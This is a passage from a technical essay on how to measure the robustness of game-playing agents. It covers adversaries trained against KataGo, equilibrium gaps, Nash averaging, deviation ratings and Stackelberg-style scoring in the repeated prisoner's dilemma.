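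More recent evidence is thinner. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and reported that the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, without training a new adversary. KataGo's first defence also looked excellent on that kind of test. A new and very strong large network was announced on KataGo's website on 8 April 2026. The win rates above were measured on networks from 2022 to 2024, and only a new adversary could show whether they still apply.

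### What the estimate depends on

Unlike true exploitability, the estimate depends on how the evaluator looked for an adversary. For example, three opponents gave very different lower bounds on the worst case for the KataGo program from the nine rounds of training. At 4,096 positions per move, the program lost 4 per cent of its games to an adversary that started from an early, unspecialised network and trained for 1,401 GPU-days. It lost 59 per cent to the adversary from the nine rounds, which had 7,337 GPU-days of training, and 66 per cent to the original KataGo of 2022, a strong player that nobody had trained to exploit it.

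Those adversaries differed in both starting point and budget. A larger budget does not always help, because training can get stuck. Three of the adversaries from the nine rounds did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, but the final adversary beat all of those versions, so the earlier failures were not evidence of robustness.

An adversary's win rate also depends on whether it could train against its target. The ring-building adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low rates reflect the lack of access more than any resistance to the attack, since human players have beaten both programs with the ring strategy.

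The estimate therefore behaves like the lowest score over a collection of opponents. It is clone-invariant, but a better adversary found later can make the tested agent look worse.

### Publishing a fixed procedure

One reply is that evaluators could agree on and publish a procedure that specifies the algorithm, the level of access, the starting network and the number of GPU-days. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* comes close to this by defining "practical exploitability" as the success rate of an adversary trained to convergence with PPO, a common learning algorithm. Two laboratories that followed the same procedure would get the same score, apart from chance variation in training.

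This makes scores comparable, but they measure how an agent does against that procedure. As with the limit on how often opponents may play paper, the evaluator has chosen a rule for determining opponents instead of a list of them.

The procedure may also work better against some agents than others. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compared agents for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI contests. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin's agent searches before it moves, and one version won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL. An attack that other researchers had developed against ByteRL won 90.1 per cent of games against ByteRL and 61.9 per cent against Rubin's agent.

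Search may well have made the agent harder to exploit, but it may also have made learning harder for an attack designed around ByteRL. A version of the agent that considered four times as many possible hands lost more often, 69.3 per cent of the time. Rubin ran the attack only once on each agent, so this could be a real effect or chance variation in training.

A fixed procedure for training adversaries is still a much better test than a fixed adversary. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that does not adapt, so a developer could easily pass a test against a published adversary. Passing is harder if the procedure trains a new adversary against each agent. Developers could still run the procedure themselves and train their agent until it resisted, as in the nine rounds, but the agent could remain vulnerable to adversaries trained from a different starting point.

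### Effort as the measure

The other reply is to score an agent by how hard it is to beat, which is appealing when adversaries beat every agent. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test based on competitive Pokémon battles, after three million training steps, adversaries won about 100 per cent of their games against each of the four agents tested. One agent in the study had won games against a player good enough to qualify for the world championships. The final win rates cannot distinguish such an agent from one that resigns at once, but the amount of training an adversary needs could.

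Tseng and colleagues define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats it in a given share of games, where the adversary may use no more computing power per move than the agent. The minimum is taken over a set of training methods, and that set is hard to choose. If it contains every possible program, one of them writes out a winning policy without any training, so the minimum is close to zero for any agent that some policy can beat. Using a smaller set requires a judgment about which methods to include.

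The definition also includes the attacker's access to the agent. An attacker who can read the agent's weights can copy it and win half the games without any training.

The compute needed to train an adversary also depends on which adversaries already exist. The one that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9 per cent of the compute used to train that network. But 3,378 of those days went into a 2023 adversary that served as its starting point, so anyone who already had the older adversary needed only about 293 more, or 0.7 per cent. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team needed no computing power to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, using the ring strategy after studying the adversary's games. An effort score would thus fall each time someone published a successful attack, even though the agent had not changed.

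Even the ranking of two agents can depend on how much they search. When the programs searched little, an adversary learned to beat the defended KataGo from the nine rounds sooner than Wang and colleagues' adversary had learned to beat the original. With more search, the defended KataGo was harder to beat than the original. Expressing an adversary's training compute as a share of the agent's adds another uncertainty. Wang and colleagues put their ring-building adversary at 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, while Tseng and colleagues put the same adversary at 10 per cent, because they estimated KataGo's compute differently.

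Finally, a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to make an agent lose, since another attack may take less effort. Estimates from a trained adversary can therefore understate how badly the agent can lose and overstate the effort needed to make it lose, and both errors make the agent look more robust than it is. Although a successful adversary is good evidence of a weakness, a failed one is weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator has independent reason to think the search was thorough.

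## Equilibrium as a reference point in general-sum games

It is less clear what to measure in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum game, where exploitability is a well-defined target even if the game may be too large to calculate it. The usual choice is the equilibrium gap, the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this sum as the measure for Nash equilibria with two or more players. Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, use the largest single gain instead. Both versions are 0 exactly when the policy profile is a Nash equilibrium, but they rate the whole profile, while a developer usually wants to rate one agent.

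### Why the gap no longer splits

Let *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) and *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the two players' payoffs when the first uses policy *x* and the second uses *y*. The gap is:

gap(*x*, *y*) = [max<sub>x′</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x′*, *y*) − *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*)] + [max<sub>y′</sub> *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y′*) − *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*)]

Each player's term contains the other player's policy. Collecting the terms that involve both *x* and *y* gives:

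gap(*x*, *y*) = max<sub>x′</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x′*, *y*) + max<sub>y′</sub> *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y′*) − [*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*)]

The first maximum depends only on *y* and the second only on *x*. The final bracket is the players' joint payoff. In a zero-sum game it is always 0, so the gap splits into one exploitability score for each policy. In most general-sum games, the joint payoff depends on how well the two policies fit together, and a bad fit can't be attributed to either policy alone.

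In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) describe a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, like friends who must each pick one of two cafés without calling each other. Each player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise.

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose *a* or both choose *b*, neither can gain by switching alone, so the gap is 0. If one chooses *a* and the other *b*, both earn 0 and either could gain 1 by switching alone, so the gap is 2.

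Scoring the policies separately cannot reproduce these figures. Suppose the gap were the sum of a score *f* for the first player's policy and a score *g* for the second's. The matching pairs would require *f*(*a*) + *g*(*a*) = 0 and *f*(*b*) + *g*(*b*) = 0, so the four scores would add up to 0. But the mismatched pairs would require *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) = 2 and *f*(*b*) + *g*(*a*) = 2, so the same four scores would add up to 4.

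Equilibrium policies are also no longer interchangeable in general-sum games. One laboratory may train a pair of agents that always choose *a*, while another trains a pair that always choose *b*. Both pairs have a gap of 0, but an agent from one pair earns nothing when paired with an agent from the other. Schmid and colleagues limited Student of Games to two-player zero-sum games partly because an equilibrium's guarantee is less meaningful in other games.

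### Stable outcomes that are bad for everyone

A profile can also have a gap of 0 and leave both players badly off. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, suppose each player can cooperate by giving up 1 point to give the other 3. If both cooperate, each earns 2. If both defect, each earns 0. Mutual defection nevertheless has a gap of 0, because a player who switched to cooperating alone would lose a point. Mutual cooperation has a gap of 2, because each player could gain a point by defecting alone.

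This game is one of the exceptions in which the gap splits into one part per player. Each act of cooperation adds 2 to the joint payoff whatever the other player does, so the joint payoff splits in the same way. If the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, the gap is *p* + *q*. Each policy therefore has its own score, fixed by the game alone, and the policy that always defects has the best one possible.

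Defecting is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is a best response to anything the other player does. Dominance also helps when agents learn by imitating experts. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that agents can reproduce the experts' observed behaviour exactly and still be far from equilibrium, but that their distance from equilibrium can be bounded if each expert's policy is dominant. However, there are no dominant strategies in the coordination game, or in any other game where the right choice depends on what the others do.

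### Pairing an agent with copies of itself

A tester who has only one agent can let it play with a copy of itself. In a game where both players have the same options, this gives the policy a score, *u*(*x*, *x*), that is strictly speaking population-independent, since it depends only on the policy and the game. But the score measures how well the agent does in a population made up entirely of copies of itself.

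In the coordination game, a policy that always chooses *a* scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself, and so does one that always chooses *b*. A policy that picks each action with equal probability scores only 1/2 with a copy, but it also earns 1/2 with every other partner, while a policy that always chooses *a* earns 0 if its partner chooses *b*.

The tester could instead measure the self-play gap, which is how much one copy could gain by switching policies while the other does not. In a zero-sum game of this kind, two copies average 0 against each other, so the self-play gap is the policy's exploitability. In the coordination game, always choosing *a*, always choosing *b* and mixing the two equally all have a self-play gap of 0.

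The two self-play measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a policy that cooperates with probability *p* earns 2*p* when paired with a copy of itself and has a self-play gap of *p*, so always cooperating ranks first by payoff and last by gap.

The mismatch with strangers also occurs in much larger games. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, an agent that played a version of the board game Diplomacy without communication. It did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like humans. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, separate training runs can settle on incompatible conventions about what a hint means. Even runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents that do much worse with each other than with copies of themselves.

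### Pairing an agent with an equilibrium

Evaluators could also fix the counterpart at an equilibrium policy, but then they have to choose which one. The coordination game has three equilibria: both players choose *a*, both choose *b*, or both mix equally. With a partner who always chooses *a*, *a* scores 1 and *b* scores 0. With a partner who always chooses *b*, the scores are reversed, and with a partner who mixes equally, both score 1/2. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compares this to driving, where keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria and nothing in the game makes either one the correct standard for a test.

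Realistic evaluations can have far more equilibria. Liu and colleagues built a game from the results of 17 language models on 500 prompts and found 80 equilibria in which no player randomises. They also computed 128 approximate equilibria in which players do randomise, each of which gave the models different ratings.

Game theorists have proposed rules for selecting one equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten favoured risk-dominant equilibria, which are roughly those where a player loses least if the others turn out to be playing a different equilibrium. Another rule starts with every player choosing at random, then makes the players gradually more sensitive to their payoffs until they choose only best responses. The end of this path, called the limiting logit equilibrium, is unique in almost every game. In the coordination game, a path that treats *a* and *b* alike stays at the equal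 mix, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which the friends meet only half the time.

Adopting such a rule would make two laboratories' scores comparable, much as a published procedure for training adversaries would. But the evaluators would still have chosen the rule, and another reasonable rule could give different scores.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. In general-sum games, however, computing one to high precision is PPAD-complete even with two players, as Li and Huang explain. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them efficiently. Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier because it takes only one best-response calculation per player.

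The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many games are easier. Li and Huang ran sixteen algorithms on 64 general-sum variants of Leduc poker and found a profile with a gap of at most 0.00001 in 57 of the variants. This is encouraging for anyone who needs an equilibrium of a small game, but it doesn't show which equilibrium a test should use.

### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) avoided the choice by turning the test results into a two-player zero-sum game. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the evaluator's collection, and a player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent beats the other's. At equilibrium, each player picks from a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average. An agent's rating, its Nash average, is its expected payoff against that mix.

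If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. This equilibrium is unique because, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, any mixture of equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game is also an equilibrium policy, and entropy has a single maximum over such a set.

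Nash averages are clone-invariant, meaning that adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the ratings. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time, and all three agents have a rating of 0. If the evaluator adds a copy of C, a plain average lowers A to −1.15 and raises B to +1.15, because A now faces two opponents that usually beat it, while B faces two that it usually beats. The Nash average splits C's weight equally between the two copies, so every rating remains 0.

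Copies are a practical problem because developers often submit many versions of the same agent. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a set of eight simulated agents and found that ranking errors generally increased, although some of the increase may come from having twice as many agents to rank.

A new agent that isn't a copy can still change a Nash average. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population contains only an agent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium is to pick paper, so paper rates 0 and rock rates −1. If someone adds an agent that always plays scissors, all three rate 0. The exploitability of the rock and paper agents is 1 both before and after the addition.

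Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the agents supplied determine which tasks matter, and vice versa. They also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, with one player picking agents and the other picking the hardest games for them. The human score tied for first, so they suggested that AI had not yet surpassed humans on this benchmark. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) rated a collection that included several newer agents, and the human score came seventh. They also used a different kind of game to compute the rating, so the new agents may not account for the whole change.

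Researchers still use the zero-sum version. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) again has one player pick agents and the other pick Atari games, and finds that the agent Rainbow is the strongest in its data even on the least favourable mix of games.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues extended clone-invariant ratings to general-sum games with any number of players. They replaced the Nash equilibrium with the coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept that is much easier to compute.

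To see the difference, suppose the two friends have met at café *a* on odd days and café *b* on even days, earning 1 every day. Either would have earned only 1/2 a day on average by always going to *a*, so neither regrets following the pattern. But if each friend remembers only that they went to *a* half the time, and both now choose at random, they will meet only half the time, because their separate policies do not include the shared history they had used to coordinate.

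Li and Huang show that the most a player could gain by abandoning its average policy equals its regret plus a correction. Regret is what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight minus what the player did earn. The correction is what the player did earn minus what the average policies earn together. For each friend, the regret is −1/2 and the correction is +1/2, so the possible gain is 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' corrections are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the gains are added, but in the coordination game both are +1/2. Low regret therefore guarantees a small gap in a zero-sum game but not in a general-sum one.

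A coarse correlated equilibrium keeps the coordination. It is a probability distribution over whole profiles. An imaginary mediator draws a profile from it and tells each player what to do. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain on average by deciding, before the draw, to ignore the mediator and always play one particular action. One example is tossing a coin to choose a café and sending both friends there.

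Let *σ*(*s*) be the probability that the mediator draws the profile *s*, and let *s*<sub>−p</sub> be what it tells everyone except player *p*. The deviation gain of an action *a′* is what player *p* would gain by always playing it:

*δ*<sub>p</sub>(*a′*) = Σ<sub>s</sub> *σ*(*s*) [*u*<sub>p</sub>(*a′*, *s*<sub>−p</sub>) − *u*<sub>p</sub>(*s*)]

In an evaluation, each "action" is one of the agents, tasks or prompts in the collection. Marris and colleagues rate them as follows:

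1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and actions, as small as possible.
2. Identify the actions whose gains prevent the maximum from going any lower. Record these gains as the actions' ratings and hold them fixed.
3. Repeat the process for the remaining actions until every action has a rating.

Deviation gains are linear in the probabilities, so each round is a linear program that ordinary software can solve. Each round settles at least one rating, so there are never more rounds than actions. For example, if the collection contains only rock and paper, the first round gives paper a rating of 0 and the second gives rock a rating of −1. When a two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, deviation ratings equal Nash averages apart from a constant.

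A rating is never above 0, because every game has an equilibrium in which no player gains by deviating. A rating of −3 means a player would lose 3 on average by switching to that action. The method minimizes the gains from deviating to find the equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving.

The rating is the minimum itself, which is a single number even if several distributions achieve it, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose an equilibrium. The ratings are also clone-invariant. Adding a copy of an action doesn't change which deviation gains are achievable, because the copy always has the same gain as the original and the mediator can divide the original's probability between them in any proportion.

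Marris and colleagues tried the method on 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. Two players each picked a model, and a third picked a task, earning more the further apart the two models scored on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each especially good at a different task. A tie is reasonable if nobody knows which tasks matter most, but it is little help for choosing a single model.

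### Affinity entropy

Liu and colleagues rate language models with a similar three-player game but keep Nash equilibrium as an option. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a third player picks the prompt. The king earns more when a judge prefers its model's answer, the rebel earns more when the judge prefers the rebel's, and the prompt player earns more when one answer is clearly better. The rebel gets the lowest payoff if it picks the same model as the king.

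One method selects an equilibrium by following the path that begins with random choice. Ordinary random choice isn't clone-invariant. If the coordination game contains a copy of *b*, players who choose uniformly pick *b* or its copy two-thirds of the time. This makes *b* the better choice, so the path ends with both players choosing *b*.

Choosing the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy doesn't solve the problem either. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. Liu and colleagues set the payoffs at 0 each if both swerve, −1 for the driver who swerves and +1 for the other if only one does, and −12 each if neither does. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both actions earn −1/12 on average. Adding a copy of "straight" changes which equilibrium has the highest entropy. If one driver always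 swerves and the other splits its choices equally between the two copies of "straight", the entropy is 0.693, compared with 0.689 for the previously selected equilibrium. The ratings then differ between the drivers. Swerving earns −1 and going straight −12 for the driver who always swerves, while they earn 0 and +1 for the other.

Affinity entropy corrects for copies by measuring how similar two actions' payoffs are across everything the other players might do. It treats actions with identical payoffs as one, so the path starts with equal probability on each distinct action, however many copies it has.

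Liu and colleagues tested this by adding up to 500 redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 of them, the model had fallen far down the Elo ranking but stayed first in the ranking based on the selected equilibrium. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may reflect a preference for its own answers, but that doesn't explain why only the Elo ranking changed. Of the 128 randomised equilibria they compared, the one their method selected was also the least risky for players who failed to coordinate.

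### Why clone-invariance is not enough

The following calculation applies deviation ratings to the coordination game. Let *m* be the probability that the mediator gives both players the same action, and let *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub> be the probabilities that it tells the other player *a* or *b*. A player who follows the mediator earns *m*, and one who always plays *a* earns *q*<sub>a</sub>. The deviation gains are therefore:

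*δ*(*a*) = *q*<sub>a</sub> − *m*

*δ*(*b*) = *q*<sub>b</sub> − *m*

Since *q*<sub>a</sub> + *q*<sub>b</sub> = 1, the two gains add up to 1 − 2*m*, so the larger one is at least 1/2 − *m*. Because *m* is at most 1, the larger gain is at least −1/2. A fair coin toss between "both *a*" and "both *b*" makes both gains −1/2, so *a* and *b* both have a rating of −1/2.

If we now add a copy of *a* that matches with both *a* and itself, a player who always uses one of the two versions has an expected payoff equal to the probability that the other player uses either version. By the same argument as before, all three actions have a rating of −1/2.

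Finally, we replace the copy with a new convention, *c*, that matches only with itself. The three gains add up to 1 − 3*m*, so the largest is at least 1/3 − *m*, which is never below −2/3. The mediator reaches this limit by choosing among the three matching pairs with equal probability, so all three actions are now rated −2/3.

| Actions open to both players | Rating of every action |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | −1/2 |
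| *a*, a copy of *a*, *b* | −1/2 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | −2/3 |
| *n* distinct conventions | −(1 − 1/*n*) |

An agent that always plays *a* behaves as it did before *c* was added, and earns the same with every partner it already had. Its rating has changed because someone added a different agent to the collection. If a regulator had set a limit at −0.6, the agent's rating would have crossed it.

Adding *c* to the table of actions need not change the underlying game, because in an evaluation the table lists the agents that someone has collected. The friends' city may have had a hundred cafés all along, even if the first two agents that a laboratory built only went to two of them. If adding *c* did create a different game, as one could object, even exploitability might change.

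The ratings in the coordination game all move together and keep their order, but the order can also change, as it did in the earlier example with rock and paper. Marris and colleagues find the same in a general-sum version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises players for making the same choice. All policies rate equally when the collection fully covers the three moves, but paper rates higher when there are few scissors players. This fits their definition of a rating as a summary of how good a strategy is relative to the others available.

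Affinity entropy happens to pass the test with *c*. Liu and colleagues define an action's rating as what a player would gain by switching to it, so every convention rates 0 at the equal mix, however many conventions there are. But affinity entropy, like Nash averaging, changes its ratings for rock and paper when scissors is added to the collection.

An evaluator could remove the dependence on the collection by including every policy the rules allow. The evaluator would not have to list policies that randomise, because a mixture's deviation rating is the weighted average of its parts' ratings. Even so, a game with 100 situations and two actions in each has 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) deterministic policies.

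The resulting score would also be less informative than exploitability in the games where exploitability works. It measures how a policy does when everyone else keeps to the equilibrium, but an opponent who has studied the policy has no reason to do that. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves score 0 against the equilibrium, so every mixture of them does too. The half-rock policy would tie with the policy that plays the moves equally often, even though an opponent who always plays paper beats the half-rock policy by 0.25 a round.

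## Hostile and self-interested counterparts in a repeated dilemma

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent that hurts a policy most is also the one that does best for itself. In a general-sum game, these can be different counterparts, so an evaluator who wants a worst case has to choose between them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested robustness only by experiment in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, noting that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games.

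Let the tested agent be the first player, with payoff *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*), and the counterpart the second, with payoff *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*). A policy's guaranteed payoff, or security level, is the least it earns against any counterpart:

*g*(*x*) = min<sub>y</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*)

A hostile counterpart holds the agent to exactly this amount. The alternative is a self-interested counterpart, which knows the policy and plays a best response *r* to it:

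*c*(*x*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *r*), where *r* maximises *u*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, ·)

This arrangement is a Stackelberg game. The tested agent, the leader, commits to a policy, and the counterpart, the follower, responds to it, so *c*(*x*) is the policy's commitment payoff. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) calls the highest commitment payoff in a game the Stackelberg leader value. An evaluator could subtract *c*(*x*) from that value to get something like exploitability. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) measure payoffs relative to the game's value in zero-sum games, but in general-sum games they report what a strategy earns against a best-responding opponent.

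The commitment payoff is never below the guaranteed payoff. Both are calculated against counterparts derived from the game, so neither depends on which agents an evaluator has collected. However, the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders.

### Four policies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9, so it lasts ten rounds on average, and a player who earns 3 every round expects a total of 30.

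A hostile counterpart always defects. A policy that always cooperates earns 0 against it, and one that always defects earns 1 a round, or 10 in total. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 9 in total.

A self-interested counterpart also defects against a policy that always cooperates or always defects, because its behaviour doesn't affect what that policy does next. Against tit-for-tat, it has to consider how its moves affect later rounds. The table gives the totals for four ways of playing against tit-for-tat.

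| Counterpart's behaviour | Counterpart earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| Alternates, starting with defection | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Always defects | 14 | 9 |

A counterpart facing tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating, so tit-for-tat has a commitment payoff of 30. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call policies "partners" if they are never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. A counterpart facing a partner earns the most by cooperating fully.

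The next table adds a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round. The table's last column shows how much one of two players using the same policy could gain by switching to another policy while the other does not. This gain is half the pair's equilibrium gap.

| Policy | Against a hostile counterpart | Against a self-interested counterpart | With a copy | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
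| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, defecting first | 10 | 32 | 10 | 17 |

No policy can guarantee more than 10 points, because a counterpart that always defects limits every policy to 1 point a round. Unconditional defection guarantees 10, so it ranks above tit-for-tat, which risks one point in the first round for the chance to earn 20 points more than a defector would. A measure based only on hostile counterparts does not count that possible gain.

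The hostile counterpart's behaviour is also hard to explain, because it has to accept a payoff of 14 when it could have had 30, just to hold tit-for-tat to 9. Some attackers would do that, and the guaranteed payoff is the right measure for a developer who expects to meet them. But as a general measure of how well an agent deals with others, the guaranteed payoff favours agents that never risk cooperating.

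The commitment payoff looks much better, since it ranks tit-for-tat well above unconditional defection and puts unconditional cooperation last. But it ranks the version of tit-for-tat that defects first even higher, although two copies of that policy defect for the whole game. A self-interested counterpart that knows the policy will accept the first defection and cooperate throughout, because that is the only way to get the policy to cooperate.

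### The length of the game

Tit-for-tat's commitment payoff depends on how much the counterpart has to lose in later rounds. If the game continues with probability *δ*, a counterpart that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3/(1 − *δ*), and one that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, earns 5/(1 − *δ*<sup>2</sup>). Always cooperating is better only if 3(1 + *δ*) > 5, which requires *δ* > 2/3.

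When *δ* is 0.6, the counterpart alternates between defecting and cooperating because it earns 7.81 that way and 7.5 by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat then earns 4.69 over an average of 2.5 rounds, or 1.875 a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. When *δ* is below 1/4, the counterpart always defects, and tit-for-tat earns less than unconditional defection would. At 0.2, for example, it earns 0.25 instead of 1.25.

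A known last round does less damage. If the game lasts exactly ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which leaves tit-for-tat with a total score of 27.

The game's length is part of its definition, so the score can vary with length without depending on a collection of counterparts. But a developer who doesn't know how long an agent will deal with others can't tell which ranking applies.

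### When the counterpart has several best responses

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 points and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. If a policy always offers 0, the responder gets 0 either way, so accepting and rejecting are both best responses, and the policy's commitment payoff could be 10 or 0. A policy that always offers 1 earns 9 for certain. The evaluator has to choose a rule for breaking ties, and that rule determines which policy ranks higher. The usual rule, the strong Stackelberg convention, breaks ties in favour of the leader, here the proposer.

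The repeated prisoner's dilemma has more extreme cases. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that in an endless game, a player can fix the other's average payoff per round at any level between 1 and 3, whatever the other does. One such policy cooperates with probability 3/4 after both players cooperated, 1/4 after only the other player defected, 1/2 after only the other player cooperated, and 1/4 after both defected. The counterpart averages exactly 2 whether it always cooperates or always defects, while the policy itself averages 3.67 against constant cooperation and 0.75 against constant defection. Every counterpart strategy is a best response to this policy, so assuming that the counterpart is self-interested doesn't determine the policy's score.

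Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that for almost all payoffs, a leader can do essentially as well when exact ties are broken against it as when they are broken in its favour, because it can adjust its policy slightly to remove the tie. In the ultimatum game, it would offer a very small amount instead of nothing. This result concerns the best payoff a leader can achieve, so ties can still matter to an evaluator, who has to score a particular policy.

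In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that the best policy itself is often fragile. For almost all payoffs, exactly one commitment is best for the leader under the strong convention. If that commitment is deterministic, the follower has only one best response to it. If it is randomised, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The table gives an example, with the leader's payoff first.

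| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Committing to Down earns the leader 2, because the follower chooses Left. Committing to Up earns 3, because the follower chooses Right. The leader can do better still by choosing Up with probability 1/3, just often enough to make Right as good as Left for the follower. The leader then earns 3.67 if the follower chooses Right but only 1.67 if it chooses Left.

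Choosing Up with probability 0.34 breaks the tie and earns the leader 3.66. But the follower then gets 0.68 from Right and 0.66 from Left, so by giving up 0.02 it could lower the leader's payoff by 2. A developer who trains an agent to raise its commitment payoff may well push it towards a point like this, where a tiny error by the counterpart greatly reduces the agent's payoff.

### How much the counterpart will sacrifice

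One remedy is to let the counterpart give up its own payoff up to some limit, then take the worst case over everything it might do within that limit. The counterpart is almost purely self-interested when the limit is very small, and in effect hostile when the limit is large enough to let it do anything. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) analyse this approach in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* and prove that the leader's best achievable payoff never rises as the limit increases, and that it falls from the Stackelberg leader value to the highest payoff the leader can guarantee.

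They also bound how fast it falls, based on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer each action. If the leader can always make the intended action better for the follower than the others by a wide margin, small sacrifices by the follower do little harm. Finding the leader's best policy for a given limit is NP-hard, even approximately, but scoring a given policy in a small game only requires checking each of the follower's options.

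In the repeated dilemma with *δ* at 0.9, this gives a more informative result for tit-for-tat than either extreme. A counterpart that defects once gives up 0.7 points and lowers tit-for-tat's score from 30 to 28.8. To lower that score below the 10 points that unconditional defection is guaranteed, the counterpart would have to give up about 15 of its own 30 points.

The evaluator must still choose the limit, much like the limit on how often a rock-paper-scissors opponent may play paper. Plotting each policy's score at every possible limit would avoid this choice, but there is no single ranking when two policies' curves cross, as they do here.

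### A counterpart that knows the policy

A best-responding counterpart knows from the first round how the tested agent will react to everything, which is an unusually favourable assumption for agents that rely on threats. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever, gets the same scores as tit-for-tat in all four columns of the earlier table. But if the counterpart defects by mistake in the first round and plays perfectly from then on, tit-for-tat still earns 28.8, while grim trigger earns 9 because neither player has any reason to cooperate again.

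Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, use grim trigger to show that mistakes of this kind can be unavoidable. They pair it with a policy that cooperates until the other player cooperates once, then defects for ever. A player who doesn't know which of the two it faces has to cooperate or defect in the first round, and either choice would make one of them defect for ever.

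In practice, counterparts often have time to learn. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, point out that deploying an algorithm is a form of commitment, at least in the short term, because others can then optimise against it. A company whose pricing software faces the same fixed rival thousands of times a day can find a good response without seeing the rival's code.

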